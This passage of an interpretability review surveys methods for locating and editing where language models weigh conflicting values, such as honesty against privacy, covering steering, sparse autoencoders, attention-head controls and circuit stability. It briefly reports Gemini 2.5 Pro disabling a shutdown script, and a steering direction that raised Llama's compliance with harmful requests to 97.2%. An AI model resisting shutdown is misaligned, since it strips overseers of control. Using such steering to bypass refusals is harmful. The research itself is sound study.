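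One could object that Hewitt found strange vectors because he searched for them. He sees no reason to call averages of activations or SAE directions more natural than the vectors he found, and he notes that vectors learned by gradient descent often steer better. He grants that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. His experiments show that linearity can fail badly, but they don't show how often it fails for the directions researchers usually compute.

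There is some evidence on each side. Che and Wu's method relies on subtracting loadings, and the directions it composed for unseen pairs of values moved all eight outcomes as intended, though only at one strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one sample and fail on another. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) split steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into SAE features, and the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. A vector can thus steer towards privacy without containing the feature labelled "privacy", although a poor dictionary or poor labels could also explain the mismatch.

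It is safer to treat the angle between two values' directions as a prediction of whether the values conflict, and then test it. Researchers can steer the model along each direction at several strengths, then along both together, and score both values each time.

### The case for learned features and directions

The return to neurons covers only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in MLP neurons, partly because the overlaps would create too much noise, but does expect something like it in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. Attention heads read from and write to that stream. The harm pressure that Goel and colleagues studied acted through attention, so a search limited to MLP neurons could have found what contributed to the conflict but missed where it took effect.

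Interpreting neurons also depends on learned tools. Shone and Dunlap needed the J-lens, which itself works with directions, to see that their neuron adds "John". Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates* that the lens gets its maps by averaging, over many token positions, how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later computation.

Dictionaries may also be easier for people to use. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could interpret neurons and dictionary features from image models, and the results favoured dictionaries. In language models, SAEs have revealed features nobody had thought to look for, such as ones for whether the model knows about a person. SAEs are therefore most useful before a researcher knows which considerations are in conflict. Once the conflict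 is defined, for example as privacy against honesty, a well-designed set of prompts may be more useful.

Explanations at any level, including neat descriptions of neurons, can be convincing but empty. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

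### Judging methods by use

The two best-known laboratory teams in the field no longer treat a complete account of the network as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team would judge methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and concluded that this had taught it little about what SAEs are good for. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The team now recommends trying prompts, steering and probes before more complex methods.

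In one of their examples, two instructions conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to finish a series of maths problems but would be shut down before completing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to locate anything inside the network. A researcher who finds that a model leaks Dana's diagnosis could likewise begin by stating in the prompt which value has priority, and examine the model's internals if that fails.

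A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objected that judging research by its expected use steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should keep doing curiosity-driven research.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has moved from decomposing whole networks towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This also limits the simple approach that worked on Gemini, because a conflict may leave less trace in the text and researchers will more often have to look for it in the activations.

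## Testing whether the site is about the values at all

A search of the activations can return heads or features that change the answer for reasons unrelated to the values under study. Suppose a researcher finds ten heads that affect whether a model lies to protect Dana. These heads might respond to the word "truth" in the priority clause or to a recurring topic in the dataset, such as illness. Or they might help the model judge any conduct as good or bad, including table manners. Editing them would have different side effects in each case.

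### Cue words

Researchers can test whether a feature responds to a cue word rather than a concept by putting the word into text that has nothing to do with the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into the other text. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. No feature passed every test. One possible cause is the limit on how many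 features can be active at once, which favours a stable cue such as "wait" over the many ways of wording an argument.

Neuron descriptions can mislead in a similar way. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts. When they varied the mechanism that diverts a runaway trolley, words for that mechanism appeared in the descriptions of some of the most active neurons. They caution that neither a neuron's description nor its high activity ranking shows that it influences the model's verdict.

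### Three explanations for a moral head

A model can continue "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". An attention head that changes this answer could be responding to moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any standard, or to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini try to separate these explanations in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*.

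The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. Descriptive pairs concern only the quality of a thing or situation, such as a harvest.

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed on the better version and on the kind of standard involved. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators' moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

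Each model read every phrase followed by "is morally" and by "is" alone, after two fixed example sentences. The three explanations predict different patterns in how much the heads matter:

| What the heads respond to | Moral pairs, "is morally" | Other norms, "is morally" | Moral pairs, "is" | Other norms, "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Much | Little | Much | Little |
| Any norm | Much | Much | Much | Much |
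| The word "morally" | Much | Much | Little | Little |

The score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "justified", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference in score between the two versions of a pair is the gap. To measure a head's effect, *e*, the researchers patched its output from the better version into the worse one and recorded the change in score. They then calculated

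share(h) = |e(h)| / (sum of |e| over all heads).

They had already located ten heads in each of 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using 73 older moral pairs. Before running any model on the new pairs, they wrote down their hypotheses, their analyses and how they would interpret each possible result. For example, if the confidence interval for the ratio of the heads' share on moral pairs to their share on other norms fell entirely between 0.8 and 1.25, they would conclude that the heads were not meaningfully selective for moral content. They ran the models on every candidate pair and used only the annotators' ratings to decide which pairs counted.

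### The same heads for every norm

The ratio of the located heads' share on moral pairs to their share on other norms was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within the range set in advance. The heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads without "morally", so they were not just responding to that word. The second of the three explanations fits best.

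The heads seem to help with evaluation in general, not only with norms. In an extra test, the researchers wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same on these pairs as on pairs about norms. Their share was somewhat smaller, though, for phrases about things.

The models also depended on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. Doing the same to random sets of ten heads removed about 1%. The effect also appeared in 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which other researchers had written, so a quirk of the new pairs cannot explain it. In those scenarios, removing the located heads cut the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37%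 to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

The answer format mattered more. When models chose between options labelled A and B, removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only about half the models. The study also used short English phrases and no chat format, so the heads' role in a conversation is uncertain.

### Features that detect the word "morally"

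The SAE features gave a different result. The researchers had selected features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones in 14 dictionaries trained on seven of the models. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". They swapped the last words and measured the features' average activity in one dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
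|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The new pairs confirmed in all 14 dictionaries that the last word affected the features' activity much more than the content did. With "morally" at the end, the features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. Without it, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level. When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence instead, the features were hardly more active than with no cue. The features mostly detect a moral word at the token where the researchers read the activations.

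Features selected by comparing moral pairs with other norms, all ending in "is morally", depended more on content. In 11 dictionaries, they were 9% to 40% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. A better comparison set can therefore improve the features selected, although these dictionaries captured little of what changed between the two versions of a pair.

### What is specific to morality

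The models can identify which standard applies. When given a phrase followed by "is a matter of" to complete, their most likely standard matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

This information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used the J-lens to find the direction associated with moral words. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, lowered the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the models. Gaps on other pairs fell less or not at all. By comparison, ablating the ten located heads lowered the moral gap by a median of 18% on the same kind of prompt, but it also damaged other judgments.

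A part of the model that affects only moral pairs may still be responding to their topics. To check this, the researchers wrote "twins", pairs of situations that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In four Llama models, removing neurons selected for their response to moral pairs had lowered the moral gap by 5% to 9% and barely changed the other gaps. On the twins, removing the same neurons weakened both judgments about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to the situation more than to the moral standard.

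The prompts about Dana could be paired with a version in which Dana herself asks whether her absence is related to her health. The illness and the note on file stay the same, but there is no longer a reason to hide the truth from her. A head that responds only to illness should respond equally to both versions.

### Three lessons about controls

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* also shows how ordinary comparisons can make a head look more specific than it is. In this invented example, a researcher suspects that head H is specific to moral judgment.

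| Pairs | Effect of H | Total effect of all heads | Share of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs used to choose H, "is morally" | 0.60 | 2.0 | 30% |
| Neutral pairs, "is typically" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Etiquette pairs, "is morally" | 0.40 | 2.0 | 20% |
| New moral pairs, "is morally" | 0.42 | 2.1 | 20% |

**Comparing shares is more informative than comparing raw effects.** H's raw effect is six times as large on the first moral pairs as on the neutral ones. Part of that increase isn't specific to H, because the heads as a whole have twice the effect on the moral pairs. H's share of the total effect is three times as large. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger raw effect on moral pairs than on the original controls, so a raw comparison would have labelled most of the heads moral. The top head's ratio was 4.6 for raw effects and 2.4 for shares.

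**The controls should have the same frame as the moral pairs.** The neutral pairs end in a different phrase, so H may be responding to the ending. Comparing the moral pairs with etiquette pairs that have the same ending lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.5. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average raw effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on the original controls, but only 1.03 times as large as on other norms with the same ending and answer words. The original controls also differed in content and answer words, so the ending may not account for the whole difference.

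A site should be tested on different pairs from the ones used to select it. The researcher chose H because its share was large on the first moral pairs, but that was partly luck. On new moral pairs its share is 20%, the same as on etiquette pairs, so the ratio of the two is 1.

Testing on new pairs does not remove every bias, because any two sets of pairs divide the effect among heads a little differently. Heads chosen on moral pairs may therefore have a larger share of the effect on new moral pairs than on other norms, even if they have nothing to do with morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini measured this bias by also choosing heads on the other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on other norms. Heads chosen on other norms had a share 1.01 times as large on other norms as on moral pairs. An advantage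 for moral pairs counts as evidence only if it clearly exceeds the advantage in the reverse test.

### What this means for conflicts between values

If one pathway handles every kind of evaluation, honesty and privacy may interact there, and there may be no site specific to that pair. A search that used only prompts about honesty and privacy would still find the shared attention heads, and a researcher could easily mistake them for an honesty–privacy site. Ablating them would also weaken judgments about safety and manners, and it might not change whether the model's answer favors honesty or privacy.

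This is an inference, because each pair in the study had one clearly better version and none set two values against each other. Values also differ in how models represent them, even if the heads that use those representations are shared. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied five moral concerns from psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models. For each concern, they found a different direction that separated moral text from text about social conventions. In 68 of 70 cases, steering along a direction changed the model's questionnaire score for that concern roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering also shifted answers about politics and Schwartz's values, so its effects were not confined to one concern.

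The evidence that models represent the conflict itself is weaker. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found directions for six moral concerns and for 15 kinds of dilemma in a small OLMo model. The directions for the six concerns had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts. The moral directions may share something specific to morality or only emotional charge, and the study did not test these separately.

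For each dilemma, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of its direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns. The average was only 12%, compared with about 4% for planes spanned by unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson interprets much of the remaining 88% as a representation of the conflict, but also acknowledges that differences in style are a likely cause. The dilemmas were short narratives, while the examples for single concerns were plain statements. Estimating each dilemma's direction from only 16 pairs in 2,048 dimensions also adds noise. A fairer test would compare the same story with and without the conflict, as in the two notes about Dana.

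If a model represents values separately but evaluates them with shared components, the best place to edit may be where one value's information enters those components. Goel and colleagues did something similar when they suppressed the "refuse and redirect" feature only where certain attention heads read it.

### A conflict with no compact site

Some searches find no usable site. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a conflict between accuracy and deference to authority. They put 398 multiple-choice questions to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, each with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the statement but switched to the professor's answer with it.

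The researchers patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. They calculated the same recovery score that Chen, Ying and colleagues used for sycophancy, limited to the range from 0 (no change) to 1 (the original preference fully restored). A selective site should give a higher score in cases where the hint changed the answer than in similar cases where it did not.

Seven patching tests found no such site. One of them scanned six layers at the last 24 tokens of the input, using 33 changed cases and 33 controls. At some combinations of layer and token, patching restored more of the preference for the correct answer in the changed cases than in the controls. This advantage disappeared when the researchers patched the selected sites together and when they tested selected sites on held-out cases. The scan covered 144 combinations, so some would look promising by chance.

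A site may still exist despite this result. The score measures a preference between two tokens, and Li and colleagues note that limiting its range and dividing it by a hint effect that differs between cases both make the groups harder to compare. A site that carried the professor's opinion equally in both groups would fail the test even if the model's answer depended on it. Chen, Ying and colleagues found a few heads that carried a user's opinion in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were looking for the route the opinion took. The search for the authority hint also required the site's effect to be specific to the cases where the model gave in. The influence may be spread over many parts of the network, or these methods may have missed it.

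### A checklist of controls

| Control | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove the value's name, replace it with a synonym, move it, and insert it into unrelated text | The part detects a word |
| Test other norms with the same prompt format and answer words | The part serves judgment in general, or responds to the format |
| Write twins that change only whose interests are at stake | The part responds to the topic |
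| Ask people who do not know the intended categories to label the prompts | The prompts do not contain the intended contrast |
| Compare shares of the total effect | All parts have larger effects on one set of prompts |
| Choose parts on one set of prompts and test them on another, then repeat the selection in reverse | The result comes from luck or from ordinary differences between datasets |
| Ablate random parts from the same layers | Any ablation of that size would do similar damage |
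| Repeat the test on other people's prompts and in another answer format | The result depends on one dataset or format |
| Write down the analysis and the smallest difference that matters before looking at results | The researcher chose the analysis to suit the data |

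## Checking whether the site stays put

Anyone editing the model needs a site that stays the same through several kinds of change, such as a new set of prompts. Suppose a search with the prompts about Dana finds ten attention heads that pass every control for specificity. A colleague repeats the search with new prompts and also finds ten heads, but only six of them are on the first list. Editing the first ten might fix something peculiar to the first prompts and leave the conflict in place.

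| What changes | Why an editor needs the site to stay the same |
|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | The edit should not depend on which examples the researcher happened to use |
| The wording | Users will phrase the request in ways the researcher did not |
| The language | An edit based on English prompts may fail in Chinese |
| Analysis choices, such as the type of ablation | Another careful researcher might edit different parts |
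| The random starting values (the seed) of a sparse autoencoder | The feature may exist in only one dictionary |
| The weights, through further fine-tuning | An edit may stop working after the next update |
| The model | Results from one model may not apply to another |

### The Jaccard index

The usual measure of overlap between two searches is the Jaccard index, J, which is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Tanwar and Atanasova used this ratio for their neuron lists. The two searches above found 14 different heads in total and share six, so J = 6/14 = 0.43. An index of 0.8 would require nine of the ten heads to match (9/11 = 0.82). Two random lists of ten from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share only 0.1 heads on average, so 0.43 is far above chance.

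The index counts every head equally. If the six shared heads produce 90% of the effect, editing the heads on either list would have much the same result. The index also depends on the size of the lists, so a list of ten heads scores only 0.1 against a list of 100 that contains all ten.

### New samples of the same data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change from one dataset to another. Each circuit was a set of edges, the connections between a model's components. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks: choosing the right name to complete a sentence, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a later year than the one in the prompt. None of these tasks involves values.

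The researchers drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling with replacement, which repeats some examples and leaves out about 37%. The circuits from these samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 for fresh datasets of the same kind and 0.80 for rephrased prompts, but the 0.80 isn't directly comparable because the researchers didn't rephrase the prompts for the verb task.

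Some of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the faster approximation that makes larger searches practical, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Circuits were also less stable in the Llama models than in the much smaller GPT-2, so they may be even less stable in larger models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average index of above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

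Better methods can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared a standard method, EAP-IG, with their own, CEAP. Both move the input from one prompt to another in *K* small steps. If a(k) is the activity on an edge at step *k* and g(k) is the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activity, the scores are

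EAP-IG: (a(K) − a(0)) × average of g(k)

CEAP: sum of g(k) × (a(k+1) − a(k)).

Suppose the activity rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The edge has changed the output by 2, which is its CEAP score. EAP-IG gives it 1 because it treats the activity as rising evenly over both steps. On the same three tasks, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits from different samples generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

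### New wordings

Rewording remains a problem with CEAP, because the network can use different circuits for different sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model shifted towards singular verbs.

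This seems to contradict the index of 0.80 for rephrased prompts. One possible reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged the edge scores over each dataset. Two datasets can have similar averages even if individual prompts use different circuits.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights would use one circuit for all templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the models may just have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

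The prompts about Dana are split evenly between two wordings, "Is it the same with Dana?" and "Is it different with Dana?" A search that averages over both could return a list of heads that fits neither. It is safer to search each wording separately and compare the lists before combining the data.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying a sequence of tokens, another task unrelated to values. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits'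 performance.

The tests could detect a real difference. When the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, the circuits differed in both their edges and what they computed.

Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also warn against the common shortcut of testing a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections intact. The shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the search had selected.

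Analysis choices can cause larger differences. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a 28-edge circuit with one set of options and a 10-edge circuit with another. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet both reproduced the model's answers about equally well.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied such choices on one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, choosing the right name. He combined options from published work for seven choices, including the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.04.

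Differences in circuit size explain some of this. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and the index for a pair with one of each can never exceed 0.001. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size by whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread. These descriptions differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same size. The searches found something real, but two reasonable analyses could still point an editor to different layers.

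The circuits also disagreed about which examples they got right. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where 0 means no more agreement than the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance. The average was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. If the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, they should have made similar mistakes. However, the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so some may have been poor descriptions of the model rather than alternative mechanisms.

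The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, while Mahale varied it. So someone editing the model can't assume that two lists of heads with no overlap are equivalent. They can test this directly by ablating the heads in each list on the prompts used to find the other, and checking whether the answers change in the same way.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

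Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee that holds under small changes to the dataset. Their method usually runs a circuit search 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability *p* before each run. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the search includes it with probability above a threshold τ, and as outside the circuit if the search excludes it with probability above τ. The method makes no decision about the remaining components and leaves them out.

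The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a certified component keeps its status if someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. To cover changes to five examples at the same threshold, *p* must be at least 0.89, which leaves each run with about 11% of the data. Che and Wu wrote at most 50 requests for each of their first ten pairs of values, so each run on one pair would have at most about six requests. Larger datasets allow much stronger guarantees, which covered up to 59 changes in tests by Anani and colleagues.

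The method takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search, because the runs can reuse most of the calculations. In GPT-2 small, on three simple language tasks, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges. Anani and colleagues have not tested the method on larger language models.

The guarantee does not cover rewording the whole dataset, changing the analysis or retraining the model. It also does not establish specificity. If every prompt contains the word "truth", a head that detects the word could easily be certified.

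### Values with and without a prompt

Evidence about values themselves is scarcer. *NeST* (2026) used probes to locate safety neurons and repeated the search. The resulting lists of neurons had an average Jaccard index of 0.77 across probes trained with different seeds and 0.90 across different sets of harmful requests. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one value, safety.

Researchers studying a conflict between values often state in the prompt which value comes first. This may engage different parts of the network from the values a model expresses by default. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared prompted and default expression for Schwartz's ten values. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries with no system prompt, and answers with a system prompt that favoured a value. For each condition, they computed a direction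 for every value as the usual difference in average activations.

The "unprompted" and "prompted" directions for a value partly overlapped. To see how much this mattered, Han and colleagues also removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. The table shows how much steering raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Open answers (10-point scale) |
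|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

After the overlap between the two directions was removed, the prompted direction kept about three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire, and the unprompted one kept about a quarter. In open answers, each kept about half, so the apparent advantage of the prompted direction may depend on the format. Removing the overlap also shortens a direction, which would by itself weaken its effect.

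The components unique to the prompted directions seem to reflect a general tendency to obey the prompt more than any particular value. When Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart, the differences for the ten values pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average difference while a system prompt encouraged it to comply with harmful requests. The success rate on AdvBench rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

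A head that responds to the privacy clause in the Dana prompts might carry the same tendency. Researchers can check by testing the head on the prompts without a clause, as Che and Wu did with their shared axis.

### Other languages

The value directions worked fairly well across languages. Han and colleagues computed them from English text and used them to steer answers to translated questionnaires. The unprompted directions raised scores by 1.86 points in English, 1.29 in Korean, 1.37 in Chinese and slightly more than 2 in French and Spanish. On dilemmas that set two values against each other, the effect was only moderately weaker outside English. These tests show that steering towards one value also works in other languages, but they don't show that the model resolves the conflict in the same place in each language.

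Neuron lists may depend more on language. In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 12 Chinese social values, such as integrity and the rule of law, in four models. They looked for neurons that were active mainly on text about one or a few of the values, first in English and then in Chinese. In Mistral, the lists for different values overlapped in a similar pattern in both languages. For example, the lists for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily in each. But the overlap was generally greater in Chinese.

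Hu and colleagues suggest that the neuron lists for different values overlap more in Chinese than in English because Chinese has a richer vocabulary that activates more neurons together. A simpler explanation is that they kept the most specific 2% of neurons for Chinese and 1.5% for English, and longer lists tend to overlap more. They also compared different values within the same language, which doesn't show whether the English and Chinese lists for the same value match. Someone editing the model would need to know that.

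### Retrained dictionaries

Sparse features add another source of instability because the dictionary is itself trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. With about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match under another seed fell from 92% in a dictionary of 512 features to 55% in one of 32,768, although the larger dictionary also allowed more features to be active at once.

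Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and estimated how often each feature reappeared:

p = number of other SAEs with a match / 95.

About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Longer training reduced this unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs that penalise total activity were much more stable than those that keep a fixed number of active features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

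The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. But they were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE. Each SAE divided that region differently, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues could build a more stable dictionary by pooling the features that reappeared most often.

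This check is needed even when a feature has a convincing description. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well. For a feature that seems to determine whether the model favors honesty or privacy, researchers should train a few more SAEs, find the closest match in each, and test whether switching off the match has the same effect as switching off the original. If no single feature matches, they can test the small group of features that covers the same directions.

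### Further training and other models

Fine-tuning can change a site's influence even if its location stays much the same. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* found that instruction training changed the size of the attention heads' effect on moral judgments but barely changed how that effect was divided among them.

Yu and colleagues found something similar for directions. All seven base models in their study already separated the five moral concerns from social conventions. Instruction training increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made steering about three times as effective in the Llama model, but reduced its effect by between half and three quarters in the Qwen models. A steering strength that works before an update may therefore be far too strong or too weak afterwards.

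Directions can also rotate. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) used cosine similarity to compare the refusal direction before ordinary instruction fine-tuning with the direction during it. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply early in training and consistently strongly in the deeper layers.

The type of training may matter too. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), the values a model expresses change mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from sample answers. Standard preference training changes those values little, partly because the preferred and rejected answers often express similar values. The study measured only behaviour, but its findings suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the first stage after which to repeat the search.

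Evidence from comparing models is mostly about general location. Ma and colleagues found that the heads that best predict the main values are in the middle layers of several models, but a head in one model has no exact counterpart in another. Models trained from the same base are easier to compare. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) found that "value neurons" in two such models overlapped more than expected by chance, but "value" in that paper means expected reward, not a human value.

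### What researchers have tested for conflicts

Che and Wu ran the clearest resampling test for conflicts between values. The order of honesty and privacy along their axis was stable in one model but not in another. Yuan and colleagues' gate between ethical frameworks also worked on a second collection of dilemmas. Analysis choices have also been a problem, since Tanwar and Atanasova's results for some reward models depended heavily on the type of ablation.

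There seem to be no published tests of whether a conflict site stays the same across languages, retrained SAEs or further fine-tuning. Rewording has been only partly tested, because removing a priority clause changes a prompt much less than asking the question in a new way. An editor working on the Dana conflict would have to run these checks on the model being edited and repeat the search after each round of training.

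## Editing at the site and measuring what else changes

If the attention heads found with the Dana prompts are specific to the conflict and turn up again in repeated searches, a researcher can edit them in several ways. The choice depends on whether the conflict is interference or a trade-off.

| Edit | What it does | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress a shared part | Reduces the output of a neuron, weight or feature, often to zero | Interference, if neither value needs what the part carries |
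| Scale heads | Multiplies the output of certain heads by a constant | Interference, if a head reacts too strongly |
| Gate a path | Stops one component from affecting another in chosen cases | Interference on one connection, or a trade-off where the priority depends on the situation |
| Steer a direction | Adds to, removes or fixes a direction during a run | A trade-off, because the strength is adjustable |
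| Fine-tune the located layers | Trains new weights on corrected answers, in those layers only | Interference, if the model has to learn when a rule applies |

When values interfere, the aim is to stop one from damaging the other. SPIN did this by zeroing weights that fairness and privacy shared, and scores on both rose. But suppressing a shared part weakens both values if both depend on it, as with head C in the telephone example. Fine-tuning is more flexible, but it can create new interference, as when training for truthfulness reduced activity in the refusal heads that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

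When two values trade off, someone has to choose the balance, so the edit should be adjustable. Che and Wu composed directions, and Yuan and colleagues used a gate, to shift the balance between two values by an adjustable amount.

Scaling a head is adjustable too, but it applies the same change to every prompt. In the telephone example, head A adds 1.8 to the logit difference in favour of disclosing the diagnosis, and head B subtracts 2.3. If a developer multiplies B's output by *s*, the difference becomes

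1.8 − 2.3s,

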